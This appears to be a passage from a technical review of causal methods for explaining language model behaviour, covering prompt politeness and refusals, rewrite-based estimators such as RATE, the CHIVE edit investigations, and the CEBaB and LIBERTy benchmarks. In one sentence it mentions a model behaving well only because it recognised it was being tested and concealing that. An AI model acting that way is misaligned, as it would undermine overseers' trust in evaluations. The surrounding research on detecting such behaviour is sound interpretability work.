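| Method | Both polite | Both plain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the conversations as logged | 32.5% | 20% | +12.5 points |
| Compare conversations with the same first reply | 50% or 10% | 50% or 10% | 0 |
| Account for the order of events | 22% | 26% | −4 points |

Only the last row is right. Comparing logged conversations gives a biased estimate because users often become polite after a refusal, and one refusal makes another more likely. The first reply is therefore a confounder for the second message. It is also a mediator for the first message, since a polite first message reduces later refusals by preventing the first one. Comparing only conversations with the same first reply leaves that benefit out of the estimate.

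The solution is to weight each possible first reply by how often it follows the chosen opening:

E[Y₂(t₁, t₂)] = Σ P(Y₁ = y | T₁ = t₁) × E[Y₂ | T₁ = t₁, Y₁ = y, T₂ = t₂].

Here T₁ and T₂ are the wordings of the two messages, and Y₁ and Y₂ show whether the model refused them. If both messages are polite, the formula gives 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%. The formula assumes that the log contains everything else that affects both replies. If the log left out a system prompt that made the model refuse both times, the first refusal would appear to have caused the second.

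An analyst can avoid most of this by studying only opening messages, as Zhu and colleagues did. A refusal yesterday may change how a user opens today's conversation, but if the model has no stored memory, it can affect today's response only through what the user writes. Later conversations also come only from users who stayed. Zhu and colleagues found that people whose early wording was more varied tended to keep using the service longer. If refusals also drive people away, staying is a collider between early wording and refusals.

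Simulation doesn't easily solve the problem for longer conversations. Potts and Sudhof had newer models respond to 2,000 WildChat prompts, but used only single-turn conversations because they could not assume that simulated user replies would be valid.

### A method for sequences of text

In *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) developed a method for estimating how a feature's effect depends on where the feature appears in a text. They divide the text into segments, such as sentences, and record whether each segment has the feature. A segment's other features may affect the outcome and may also depend on earlier segments.

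To summarise those other features, the method has an open language model reproduce the text and extracts the model's internal representation of each segment. A neural network then reduces each representation to a few numbers, called a deconfounder. Given which segments contain the feature, these numbers should predict the outcome as well as the full representations do. The method works backwards from the last segment, much as the two-turn formula averages over what could happen in between.

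Earlier segments may almost determine whether a later one has the feature, which threatens overlap. Nakamura and Imai therefore don't ask what would happen if every segment had it. They multiply the odds of the feature by a chosen number δ, so that a probability p becomes

δp / (δp + 1 − p).

If 40% of opening sentences were polite, setting δ to 2 would raise the share to 57%. Where the feature never occurs, the probability stays at zero, so the method doesn't have to estimate an outcome that the data could not contain.

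The researchers applied the method to an experiment by Fong and Grimmer, in which Americans read randomly assigned arguments about the 2019 Hong Kong protests and rated their support for the protesters from 0 to 100. The feature they studied was whether a text mentioned an existing US commitment to Hong Kong. Among 2,085 people who read two-sentence texts, changing how often the first sentence mentioned the commitment clearly changed average support, while changing how often the second sentence mentioned it had much less effect. In simulations, the estimates were close to the true values, but the researchers used generated numbers instead of real sentences and made sure that overlap held.

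For a single prompt, replacing the human reader with a language model requires little change. The segments would be the prompt's sentences, and the outcome would be whether the model refuses. An operator could then ask whether "please" has more effect at the start or the end. Random assignment would be unnecessary if the log contained the complete input and all the responses came from one model version.

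A conversation would require larger changes:

- The method has one outcome, which follows the whole text, while a model responds after every message. Nakamura and Imai leave repeated outcomes to future work. An operator could study only the final response and treat the earlier replies as segments of the text.
- The experimenters fixed each text in advance, but in a conversation the model writes part of it. The analysis would have to assume that, given the text so far, nothing unrecorded affects both the next message or reply and the final response. A missing system prompt could violate this.
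- The method takes the number of segments as given. Users may end a conversation because the model refused, in which case its length is a consequence of the behaviour.

### What a small experiment adds to a log

Users often choose their model, and the log may not record why. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies how to compare models in this situation. In one of its examples, a reader who likes concise writing picks a model known for it and also rates that model's summaries higher.

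Suppose half of all readers prefer short summaries. They rate a concise model 0.9 and a wordier one 0.7, while the other half rate the concise model 0.5 and the wordier one 0.7. Each model would average 0.7 if everyone used both. But if 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose the concise model, it averages 0.82 in the log.

Jin and Syrgkanis divide the problem into what each model would write and how users would rate it. They use three sources of data:

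| Source | What it contributes | Its limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Many rated outputs | The ratings come from people who chose the model |
| Randomised sample | Ratings from people who did not choose the model | It is small, because assigning models at random disrupts users |
| Simulated outputs | What every model would write for each stored input | They have no ratings |

They prove that the last two sources are enough to identify the value of each model. For an input x and a model a, that value is

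E[r(x, M)], with M drawn from the outputs of model a for x,

where r(x, m) is the average rating that output m receives for input x in the randomised sample. The log is not needed for this result, but it can make the estimates more precise.

They tested several ways of using the log to recommend a model, with summaries of news articles as the test case. They measured regret, the gap between the recommended model's score and the best available score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using 2,000 logged ratings alone gave a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for 20 randomised ratings alone. Using 200 randomised ratings alone gave 0.0121, slightly better than the log. A large biased sample can lead to better choices than a very small unbiased one, at least when the bias is modest. The researchers constructed both the logs and the experiments from one set of scored summaries, so the results do not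 show how strong the confounding is in real logs.

Jin and Syrgkanis study which model to use, but an operator could apply their approach to prompt wording instead. The operator would then need the randomised sample only for outcomes that depend on the user, such as satisfaction. Refusals can be labelled directly from the responses, so simulated responses to differently worded prompts would be enough to measure them, provided the stored input includes everything that affects the response. Jin and Syrgkanis limit their result to single-turn use because, in a longer conversation, a user's unrecorded traits influence the later messages and, through them, what the model writes.

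## Rewriting prompts to test a suspected cause

An operator who can still run the model can test the effect of politeness directly instead of inferring it from what users happened to write. The operator can reword a logged prompt, collect responses to both versions and compare the refusal rates. A human reader would remember the first version while reading the second, but a model without stored memory starts afresh on every run. Enough runs therefore reveal the average of each potential outcome, Y(1) and Y(0), for the same prompt. If the two versions differ only in politeness, no confounder can explain a difference in refusals.

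### Do edits make observational methods unnecessary?

Rewriting prompts is usually a better test than analysing the log if the researcher has access to the model, has a short list of suspected causes, and can change the suspected property without changing anything else. An analysis of the log could at best reproduce the experiment's result, and it would need assumptions that the experiment does not. But often the model is unavailable, the list of suspected causes is long, or the property can't be changed by itself.

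Companies retire old models, so a researcher with a public log may have no access to the version that wrote the responses. Running a newer model only shows how the newer model behaves. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for cases where nobody can observe the outcome of a rewrite. A language model rewrites the recorded texts, for example to make social media posts angrier, and a classifier trained on the original texts predicts the outcomes of the rewritten ones. Because such a classifier may do badly on rewritten text, the method also trains it to represent original and rewritten texts similarly. On three datasets with simulated outcomes, this gave better estimates than the methods it was compared with.

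However, if the rewriting works perfectly, the two sets of texts differ only in anger, so this training also pushes the representation to discard anger. The classifier can also pick up confounding from the recorded data, and Guo and colleagues have to assume there are no hidden confounders. Rewriting without rerunning the model is therefore still an observational method.

Privacy rules may also prevent an experiment by barring a company from sending its texts to an outside language model, and rewriting every text can be too slow and expensive, as Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) note in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*.

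There may also be too many candidate properties to test by rewriting prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 40% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level, an operator needs about 350 responses each to the original and rewritten prompts. Testing 1,000 properties would take 700,000 responses, as well as the rewrites. Searching the log first can shorten the list, although it may miss a cause if confounding hides its effect. Some properties, such as length or harmfulness, can't be edited without changing other properties too.

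### Why a single rewrite misleads

A simple program can insert "please", but changing the tone of a whole prompt usually takes a person or a language model. Language models tend to tidy a text while they rewrite it. If the rewriter makes a prompt polite and also corrects its spelling, the difference between the responses to the original and the rewrite includes the effect of correcting the spelling.

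Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, demonstrated this error with reward models. A reward model gives a response a numerical score, and developers use these scores to train language models. The property was whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its score. The researchers added typos to the reviews that did begin with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews so that the property changed and nothing else did. In one example, they had added typos to 30% of the words:

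| Version | Begins with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which makes it look as if opening vowels lower the reward model's score. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The −2.0 came from typos in the original, which GPT-4o corrected without being asked.

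### Rewriting twice

RATE, which stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, turns this comparison into a procedure:

1. Label each text according to whether it has the property.
2. Ask a language model to reverse the property and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to reverse the property again, starting from the rewritten text.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the property from the score of the one with it.
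5. Average these differences over all the texts.

The estimate never uses the original text's score. Averaging separately over the texts that originally had the property and those that didn't gives the effect on each group. These effects can differ, as they do in the refusal example.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. Let T be the property, F the features the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and C the features it may change by accident, such as spelling.

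- Equal errors: the accidental changes do not depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the property. After either rewrite, C follows the same distribution.
- Additivity: the score is a sum A(T, F) + B(C), so the accidental changes have the same effect on the score whether or not the text has the property.

The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

A(1, F) + E[B(C)] − A(0, F) − E[B(C)] = A(1, F) − A(0, F),

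which is the effect of the property. Reber and colleagues present these as conditions under which the method is sure to work, and do not claim that they always hold. A constructed case shows what happens when each one fails.

Suppose that politeness has no effect on refusals, but that the model refuses 20 percentage points less often when the user gives a reason. Suppose also that the rewriter adds a reason to 40% of the prompts it makes polite and removes any reason from the prompts it makes plain. Its errors then depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whichever version the operator starts from, 40% of the polite rewrites contain a reason and none of the plain ones do, so RATE estimates an effect of −8 percentage points when the true effect is zero.

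Now suppose that the rewriter always corrects typos, that all the logged prompts contain them, and that the model refuses at these rates:

| Spelling | Plain wording | Polite wording |
|---|---|---|
| With typos | 40% | 30% |
| Corrected | 25% | 25% |

Politeness lowers refusals of the logged prompts by 10 points. RATE compares two sets of corrected prompts and gives an estimate of zero, which is correct only for prompts as the rewriter would write them, rather than as users wrote them. Rewriting the plain prompts just once would give −15 points, overstating the reduction by 5 points.

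The assumption of equal errors also fails if the changes build up with each rewrite. Typo corrections don't build up, because the first rewrite leaves no typos to correct. But if every rewrite adds ten words, the second rewrite is ten words longer than the first. The longer version is then the polite one for prompts that were originally polite, and the plain one for the others. If length has the same effect everywhere, the errors for these two groups have opposite signs and cancel in the overall average only when half of the prompts were originally polite. An operator can check whether length builds up by comparing the lengths of the two rewrites.

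### How RATE performed

In the full typo experiment, Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words in reviews that began with a vowel. As that share rose, the naive comparison and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

They then replaced the reward model with a classifier that judges whether a review is positive, and estimated the effect of the review's length on its output, which should be almost zero. They sampled film reviews to build a series of datasets of about 9,000 each. Across the series, the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, while the share among negative reviews fell from 50% to zero. The naive estimate followed this artificial correlation closely, while RATE stayed near zero. The single-rewrite estimate was also close to zero, but drifted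 downwards as the correlation grew. The bias from using a single rewrite therefore depends on how strongly the outcome responds to the accidental changes.

Nobody knows the true effects for real reward models, but the choice of method changed the conclusions. The naive comparison showed much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. One of the models, from the company NCSOFT, was designed to correct several biases of an earlier one, including a bias towards long responses. RATE showed a smaller improvement on length than the naive comparison did. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

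### From scoring responses to writing them

The double rewrite does not require a reward model. An operator can rewrite prompts instead of responses and use the refusal rate in place of the score. Because a model's responses to the same prompt vary between runs, the operator has to estimate each refusal rate from a sample. Sampling makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

Additivity is less plausible for refusal rates, because they cannot fall below zero. If polite wording has already brought a prompt's refusal rate close to zero, correcting the spelling can't lower it much further, although it could if the wording were plain.

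Prompts may also be harder to rewrite than film reviews, because most prompts are questions or commands. When a text was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it, so Reber and colleagues had to add an instruction not to answer. A rewriter may also refuse to rewrite sensitive requests, or soften them, and these requests matter most in a study of refusals.

Some texts cannot sensibly have the property being tested. When Reber and colleagues tried to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, two rewrites turned it into a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". *RewardExplainer* (2026), which also rewrites responses to study reward models, checks that a property applies to a text before trying to change it.

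The double rewrite also tests the rewriter. If the rewriter changed only politeness, a prompt rewritten twice would have the same refusal rate as the original. A difference shows that accidental changes affect the model. Equal rates are weaker evidence that they don't, because the effects of accidental changes in the two rewrites could cancel out.

### Sensitivity to any edit

A model may change its answer after almost any edit, even one that keeps the meaning the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. Without the second figure, the first might look like evidence of gender bias.

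The share of changed answers is especially easy to misread because it counts changes in both directions, so random changes add up. In a signed average, such as the average change in the refusal rate, random changes tend to cancel over many prompts, though not if the operator studies only one.

Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens, because larger paraphrases can change more answers. On one of their questions, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of paraphrased tokens rose from 5% to 60%. They applied this comparison to an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions, which had reported that two Llama models were sensitive to gender and style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for expressive language, such as exclamations, in the smaller model.

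Repeating the original prompt to measure chance variation was not enough. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit produced more change than repeated runs did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not produce significantly more change than the paraphrase did.

These results come from only 100 descriptions, so they do not prove that gender has no effect. A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison stricter than intended. The method can find small effects in larger datasets. In 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, making the person female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B would choose "professor" by about 0.5, although this rarely changed its answer. For the refusal example, the method would compare a polite rewrite with an equally extensive one that stays plain.

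### CHIVE and behaviour in real conversations

RATE starts with a property and measures its effect. An operator who has noticed a strange behaviour needs to work in the other direction. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this search with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). Its main set of prompts is 91% WildChat conversations, with some others that involve system prompts or tools. It works in four steps:

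1. Sample. The model under study responds 30 times to each prompt.
2. Screen. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
3. Investigate. An agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collects new responses to each and compares how often the behaviour occurs. It looks for the cause and also tests rival explanations.
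4. Verify. A language model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. The evaluation data include only investigations that score at least 8.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining an animation script with a function that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the parameter "max", rounds the result down and adds the parameter "min". With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. The error also appeared with the names "upper" and "lower", but not with "multiplier" and "offset". The calculation was the same in every version, so the names caused the error.

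Karvonen and colleagues turn each investigation into up to four claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. They discard claims in between.

These thresholds suit large effects. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the rates in two batches of 30 responses differ by chance with a standard deviation of about 13 points, so a 50-point difference is very unlikely to arise by chance, even across 15 edits. But an edit with a true effect of 20 points would fall into the "false" group about a third of the time. In the real-effect log, polite wording lowers refusals of sensitive requests by 10 points, and CHIVE would count that as no effect more often than not.

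An edit to a long conversation can also change several things by accident, so Karvonen and colleagues filter the claims in three ways. They keep only behaviours with a concrete mechanism. They have an agent redo each edit from a short description, and keep the claim only if the result recurs. They drop edits that a language model flags as changing more than one factor. Redoing the edits also gives some protection against the problem Yang and colleagues describe, since an effect of accidental wording is less likely to recur when the edit is reworded.

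For Gemma, the filters and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The remaining cases have unusually simple causes, so they don't show how often language models' behaviour has a simple explanation. An investigation for the evaluation data cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

### Can tools that read activations replace the experiment?

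Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that interpret a model's internal activations. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Natural-language autoencoders describe an activation in words. Sparse autoencoders break an activation down into a few features with short labels. A predictor model read the conversation and one claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true, once with no tool and once with each tool.

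The table gives results for claims about Gemma. Each figure is the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim more probable than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
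| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. The tools often picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause for only three of the 479 true claims.

Earlier studies found such tools useful on models trained to hide an unusual behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that in those cases the hidden behaviour often shows up as content that is absent from the prompt. In their own test, the cause was already in the prompt, and the difficulty was recognising it as the cause.

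They also point out several limits of the test. The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. All three tools read activations, so the result does not cover tools that examine a model's weights or circuits. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could do, since some effects may be unpredictable until someone tries the edit. Every behaviour in the test had a clean edit that revealed its cause, but people need these tools most when there is no such edit, for example to find out whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested and didn't say so.

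Asking the model itself is not a clear improvement either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. On held-out investigations, the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation. A different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well, so there was no sign that a model has special knowledge of what causes its own behaviour.

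### Training a matching model on rewrites

Gat and colleagues use rewriting in two ways. In the direct version, they instruct a language model to change one concept in a text and keep the confounders fixed. They identify the confounders from a causal diagram. Mediators may change with the concept, unless the analyst wants only the direct effect. The direct version was more accurate in their tests, but it requires new rewrites for every text.

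Their alternative uses rewrites only during training. It teaches an encoder, a model that produces embeddings, to place a text near others that would be good substitutes for its rewrite. In one example, the concept is the quality of service in a restaurant review, and the original is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter."

| Training text | What it is | Intended distance from the original |
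|---|---|---|
| "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | A correct rewrite, with only the service changed | Closest |
| "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." | A different review with good service and the same values for the other concepts | Second closest |
| "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." | A wrong rewrite, which removes the decor and leaves the service unchanged | Third closest |
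| "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." | A review with different values for the other concepts | Furthest |

For each pair of these categories, training minimises a contrastive loss:

−log [S₊ / (S₊ + S₋)].

S₊ is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the texts that should be closer to the original, and S₋ is the same sum over those that should be further away. Here, s is a text's similarity to the original, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is small when the texts that should be closer are much more similar to the original than the others. The full loss has six parts, one for each pair of the four categories.

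After training, the analyst encodes a new review, finds the most similar existing review with the desired quality of service, and compares the model's predictions for the two. This is up to 1,000 times faster than generating a rewrite, and no text has to leave the company at that stage. Averaging over the ten closest matches made the estimates more accurate.

An operator could use such an encoder to match polite prompts in the log with plain ones. Both prompts in a pair would already have responses, so the operator could use the method even after the model had been retired. But matching can only be as good as the available candidates. Errors fell sharply when Gat and colleagues added human-written counterfactuals to the candidates, but an ordinary log seldom contains such close matches.

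The rewriter's errors can also affect the encoder. Gat and colleagues remove rewrites in which a classifier detects a change to a listed confounder, but, as Reber and colleagues point out, they do not correct for other changes. If the rewriter always corrects typos, the encoder learns to place misspelled texts next to corrected ones and may ignore spelling. Spelling would then remain a confounder if polite users make fewer typos and typos affect refusals.

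### From one prompt to a population of prompts

Editing one prompt shows how the edit changes the model's response to that prompt. Renaming the parameters explains why Gemma made an error about one script, but it doesn't show how often misleading names cause errors in other code. To find out, a researcher could collect many scripts with parameters called "max" and "min", rename the parameters in all of them and measure the average change in errors.

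Choosing prompts to investigate by how the model responded to them can make a cause look more important than it is. In the real-effect log, the model refuses 776 prompts, of which 640 are sensitive, and politeness has a larger effect on sensitive prompts. An operator who ran both wordings of randomly chosen refused prompts would find an average effect of about −8.4 points, three times the average of −2.8 over the whole log. CHIVE selects prompts by behaviour in a similar way. This is reasonable when the aim is to explain the behaviour, but the resulting effects do not apply to typical prompts.

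An operator who wants the average effect should draw prompts at random from the log, regardless of how the model responded. Testing many prompts once in each wording is also better than testing a few prompts many times. Extra runs of the same prompt reduce only the chance variation in its responses, while extra prompts also reduce the error from sampling unusual ones. The operator would need about 1,150 randomly chosen prompts, each tested in both wordings, to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of −2.8 points.

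If the data includes each request's sensitivity, the operator can instead test each kind of request separately, then reweight the results whenever the mix of requests changes.

Even if the operator rewrites a random sample of prompts, the test measures the effect of the rewriter's version of politeness, which may differ from the users' own. The operator can compare the rewrites with real polite prompts and adjust the rewriter's instruction if they differ. But if the operator plans to use the same rewriter on users' prompts before they reach the model, the rewriter's version is the right one to test.

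## Tests of the methods against known effects

Researchers cannot check an estimated effect against the log it came from, because the log contains only one of each prompt's two potential outcomes. To find out which methods work, they need datasets in which they have set the effect themselves or can measure it directly. They build such datasets in three ways.

| Approach | What is real | What it cannot show |
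|---|---|---|
| Simulated outcomes: researchers compute an outcome for each real text from a formula they chose | The texts | Whether a language model responds to text as the formula does |
| Edited pairs: people change one property of a real text, and researchers run the model on both versions | The original texts and the model's behaviour | Whether the edit also changed something else |
| Generated pairs: a causal model sets the properties, and a language model writes a text for each setting | The model's behaviour | Whether a method does equally well on text that people wrote |

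Simulated outcomes let researchers vary the strength of the confounding and repeat a test hundreds of times. But the formula that generates the outcomes may suit one method, as the linear formula in the simulations of masking suited linear regression. With edited or generated pairs of texts, a real model produces the outcomes, so the quality of the test depends on how the two texts in a pair differ. The benchmarks CEBaB, which uses edited pairs, and LIBERTy, which uses generated ones, give conflicting results on whether rewriting works.

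### CEBaB and its human edits

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. They paid workers to change one of four aspects of a review (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unmentioned, and to leave everything else unchanged. One worker edited "The food was average, but the service was terrible" so that the food was "above average". The edits brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it a star rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

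The individual concept effect is the change in a model's output between the two texts of a pair:

effect = f(edited text) − f(original text),

where f lists the probability the model gives to each possible answer. A method's error is the distance between this effect and the method's own estimate, averaged over many pairs. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Suppose polite wording changes the probabilities of refusing and answering by −0.10 and +0.10. An estimate of −0.05 and +0.05 has the right direction but half the size, so its cosine distance, which compares only direction, is 0. Its size difference is 0.07, and so is its Euclidean distance, which reflects both direction and size. An estimate of +0.10 and −0.10 has a size difference of 0 but a cosine distance of 2, the worst possible.

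The table gives the errors for BERT, which the researchers had trained to predict star ratings. Lower is better.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Euclidean | Cosine | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx (matching baseline) | Uses the output for another review with the desired aspect labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Predicts the output from the aspect labels by regression | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
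| CONEXP | Compares average outputs, without adjustment | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | Erases linear traces of the concept from the representation | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | Retrains the representation to forget the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | Measures sensitivity along the concept's direction in the representation | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit for the output among the concepts | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
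| Random guess | Subtracts one random set of probabilities from another | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

No method beat the matching baseline on all three distances. S-Learner, a form of outcome regression, came closest, and for GPT-2 it equalled or beat the baseline on every distance. TCAV and ConceptSHAP were no better than random at predicting the direction of an effect.

However, the results depend on the information each method received as well as how well it used that information. The baseline and S-Learner used both the new value of the changed aspect and predicted labels for the other aspects, while the four methods just above the random guess in the table used neither. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, but the test also included changes from negative to positive.

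The human edits are also imperfect references. In 176 cases, two edits had the same original review and the same goal, and most of these pairs were within one star of each other. But CEBaB treats "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" as differing only in ambiance, although the raters gave the first one star and the second five.

Gat and colleagues later tested rewriting by language models on CEBaB. They averaged the three distances over 24 kinds of change and five models, the newest of which were two versions of Llama 2. Rewriting had an error of 0.28 to 0.32, depending on the rewriter. Their own matching method, trained on rewrites, had an error of 0.52, compared with 0.58 for the Approx baseline and 0.66 for a randomly chosen match. On this evidence, an operator who could run the model had good reason to rewrite prompts instead of matching them.

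### LIBERTy and its causal models

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, wrote a causal model for each of three datasets and had GPT-4o write the texts, so that the references would not depend on human editors. The texts average a little over 300 words, and each dataset has roughly 900 to 1,300 pairs.

| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with a personnel officer | No violence, verbal or physical | Gender, age, race, years of service, licence, department, seniority |
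| Disease detection | A post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms, such as fever and dizziness |
| CV screening | A job applicant's personal statement | One of three levels of quality | Gender, race, age, education, social background, experience, volunteering, certificates |

In the CV data, an applicant's education comes from the equation

education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise),

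with a number code for each concept and a result kept between 0 (high school) and 3 (doctorate). Consider a white woman (race 2, gender 0) aged 33 to 44 (age 1), with a noise term of 0.2. The sum is 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. To create the counterfactual, the researchers set gender to 1 and keep the noise at 0.2. The sum becomes 1.8, so the man has a master's degree. Education in turn affects experience, social background, volunteering and certificates, so those may change too.

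GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the new values. It reuses the persona, which supplies details such as a family anecdote, and the template, an outline taken from a real statement. It always picks the highest-scoring token, so there is no random sampling. The reference effect is the difference between the explained model's outputs for the original and new statements. This is a total effect because it includes the effect of the extra degree. CEBaB's editors held the other aspects fixed, so its references are closer to direct effects.

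Toker and colleagues aim to explain what a model does with a text. Their equations don't need to describe the real world for this purpose, and the researchers don't claim that they do. They explained five models: DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5, which they trained on the data, and Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-4o, which they used without such training.

Each method gets two scores. Error distance is the average of CEBaB's three distances. Order-faithfulness measures whether a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes to the same text. Suppose a better degree changes the probabilities of the three quality levels by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.2, and volunteering changes them by −0.1, 0 and +0.1. The effects then differ by −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1. If a method's two estimates differ by −0.1, +0.2 and −0.1, the method gets two of the three signs right and scores 0.67.

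The eight methods were rewriting, five kinds of matching, concept erasure and ConceptSHAP. The table, which averages over the models and datasets, omits ConceptSHAP because that method gives only an overall ranking of concepts.

| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on an encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities for all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
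| Matching on predicted concept values (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching on an encoder without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure with LEACE (disease data, three models) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE appears only for the disease data because a symptom can be absent, whereas erasing an applicant's age has no clear meaning.

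Guessing signs at random would give an order-faithfulness of about 0.5 if there were no ties, so rewriting did no better than chance on average. For Llama-3.1 on the disease data, rewriting scored only 0.10. Ties may explain this low score, because when two rewrites both leave the output unchanged, their estimated difference is zero, which matches neither a positive nor a negative sign.

Gat and colleagues, who proposed order-faithfulness as a requirement, proved that methods based on approximate counterfactuals rank average effects correctly if the model's average output for the approximate texts is the same as under the real intervention. LIBERTy's results suggest that the rewrites did not meet this condition.

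Even the best method can mislead an auditor. When GPT-4o screened CVs, the three concepts with the largest average effects were work experience, education and race. The best matching method replaced race with age in the top three, and rewriting replaced it with social background.

### Why the benchmarks disagree about rewriting

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB overstated how well rewriting works. People and language models both change a text by making small edits, so a rewriter can score well by imitating human editors. In LIBERTy, a change has to follow the causal model, which the rewriter has not seen. They think matching does better than rewriting there because it uses texts that came from that causal model.

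Gat and colleagues built a second dataset in which GPT-4 wrote both the texts and the edited versions, and report patterns similar to those on CEBaB. Rewriting therefore seems to do well when the reference is itself an edit, even if the text is synthetic.

The second part fits LIBERTy's own results less well. In the disease data, five of the seven symptoms affect no other concept, so the correct change is to add, remove or adjust one symptom. A small edit should do best there, but rewriting had its highest error on this dataset, 0.67, compared with 0.47 for workplace violence and 0.52 for CVs. Approx also ignores the causal model, since it looks for a text with the same values for all the other concepts and so leaves out any resulting changes in them. It still beat rewriting on all three datasets.

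Another explanation is that LIBERTy's synthetic texts favour matching. GPT-4o wrote every text available for matching, using a limited set of concepts, personas and templates. Close matches are therefore easier to find than in a log of real prompts, and they share the reference text's style. Gemini wrote the rewrites, so comparing an original with its rewrite also measures any effect of replacing GPT-4o's style with Gemini's. RATE avoids this error by rewriting twice. Toker and colleagues also averaged each matching estimate over three matches, which tends to lower the error.

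LIBERTy's references contain accidental changes as well. In one published pair, the only concept that changes is the applicant's social background, from low to medium. But GPT-4o rewrote the whole statement and added that the applicant has led teams. LIBERTy counts this addition as part of the effect, because GPT-4o is part of the process that produces the text, but an operator who wanted the effect of social background alone would consider it an error.

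The winning method's encoder is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label, much like one of the explained models. The method's error was 0.16 for that model, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.48 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.50, 0.62 and 0.58 for rewriting. Its lead over rewriting therefore shrank from 0.34 for the similar model to 0.10 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o on the CV data, rewriting had the lowest error of any method, 0.43 against 0.50, although it still ranked effects less accurately.

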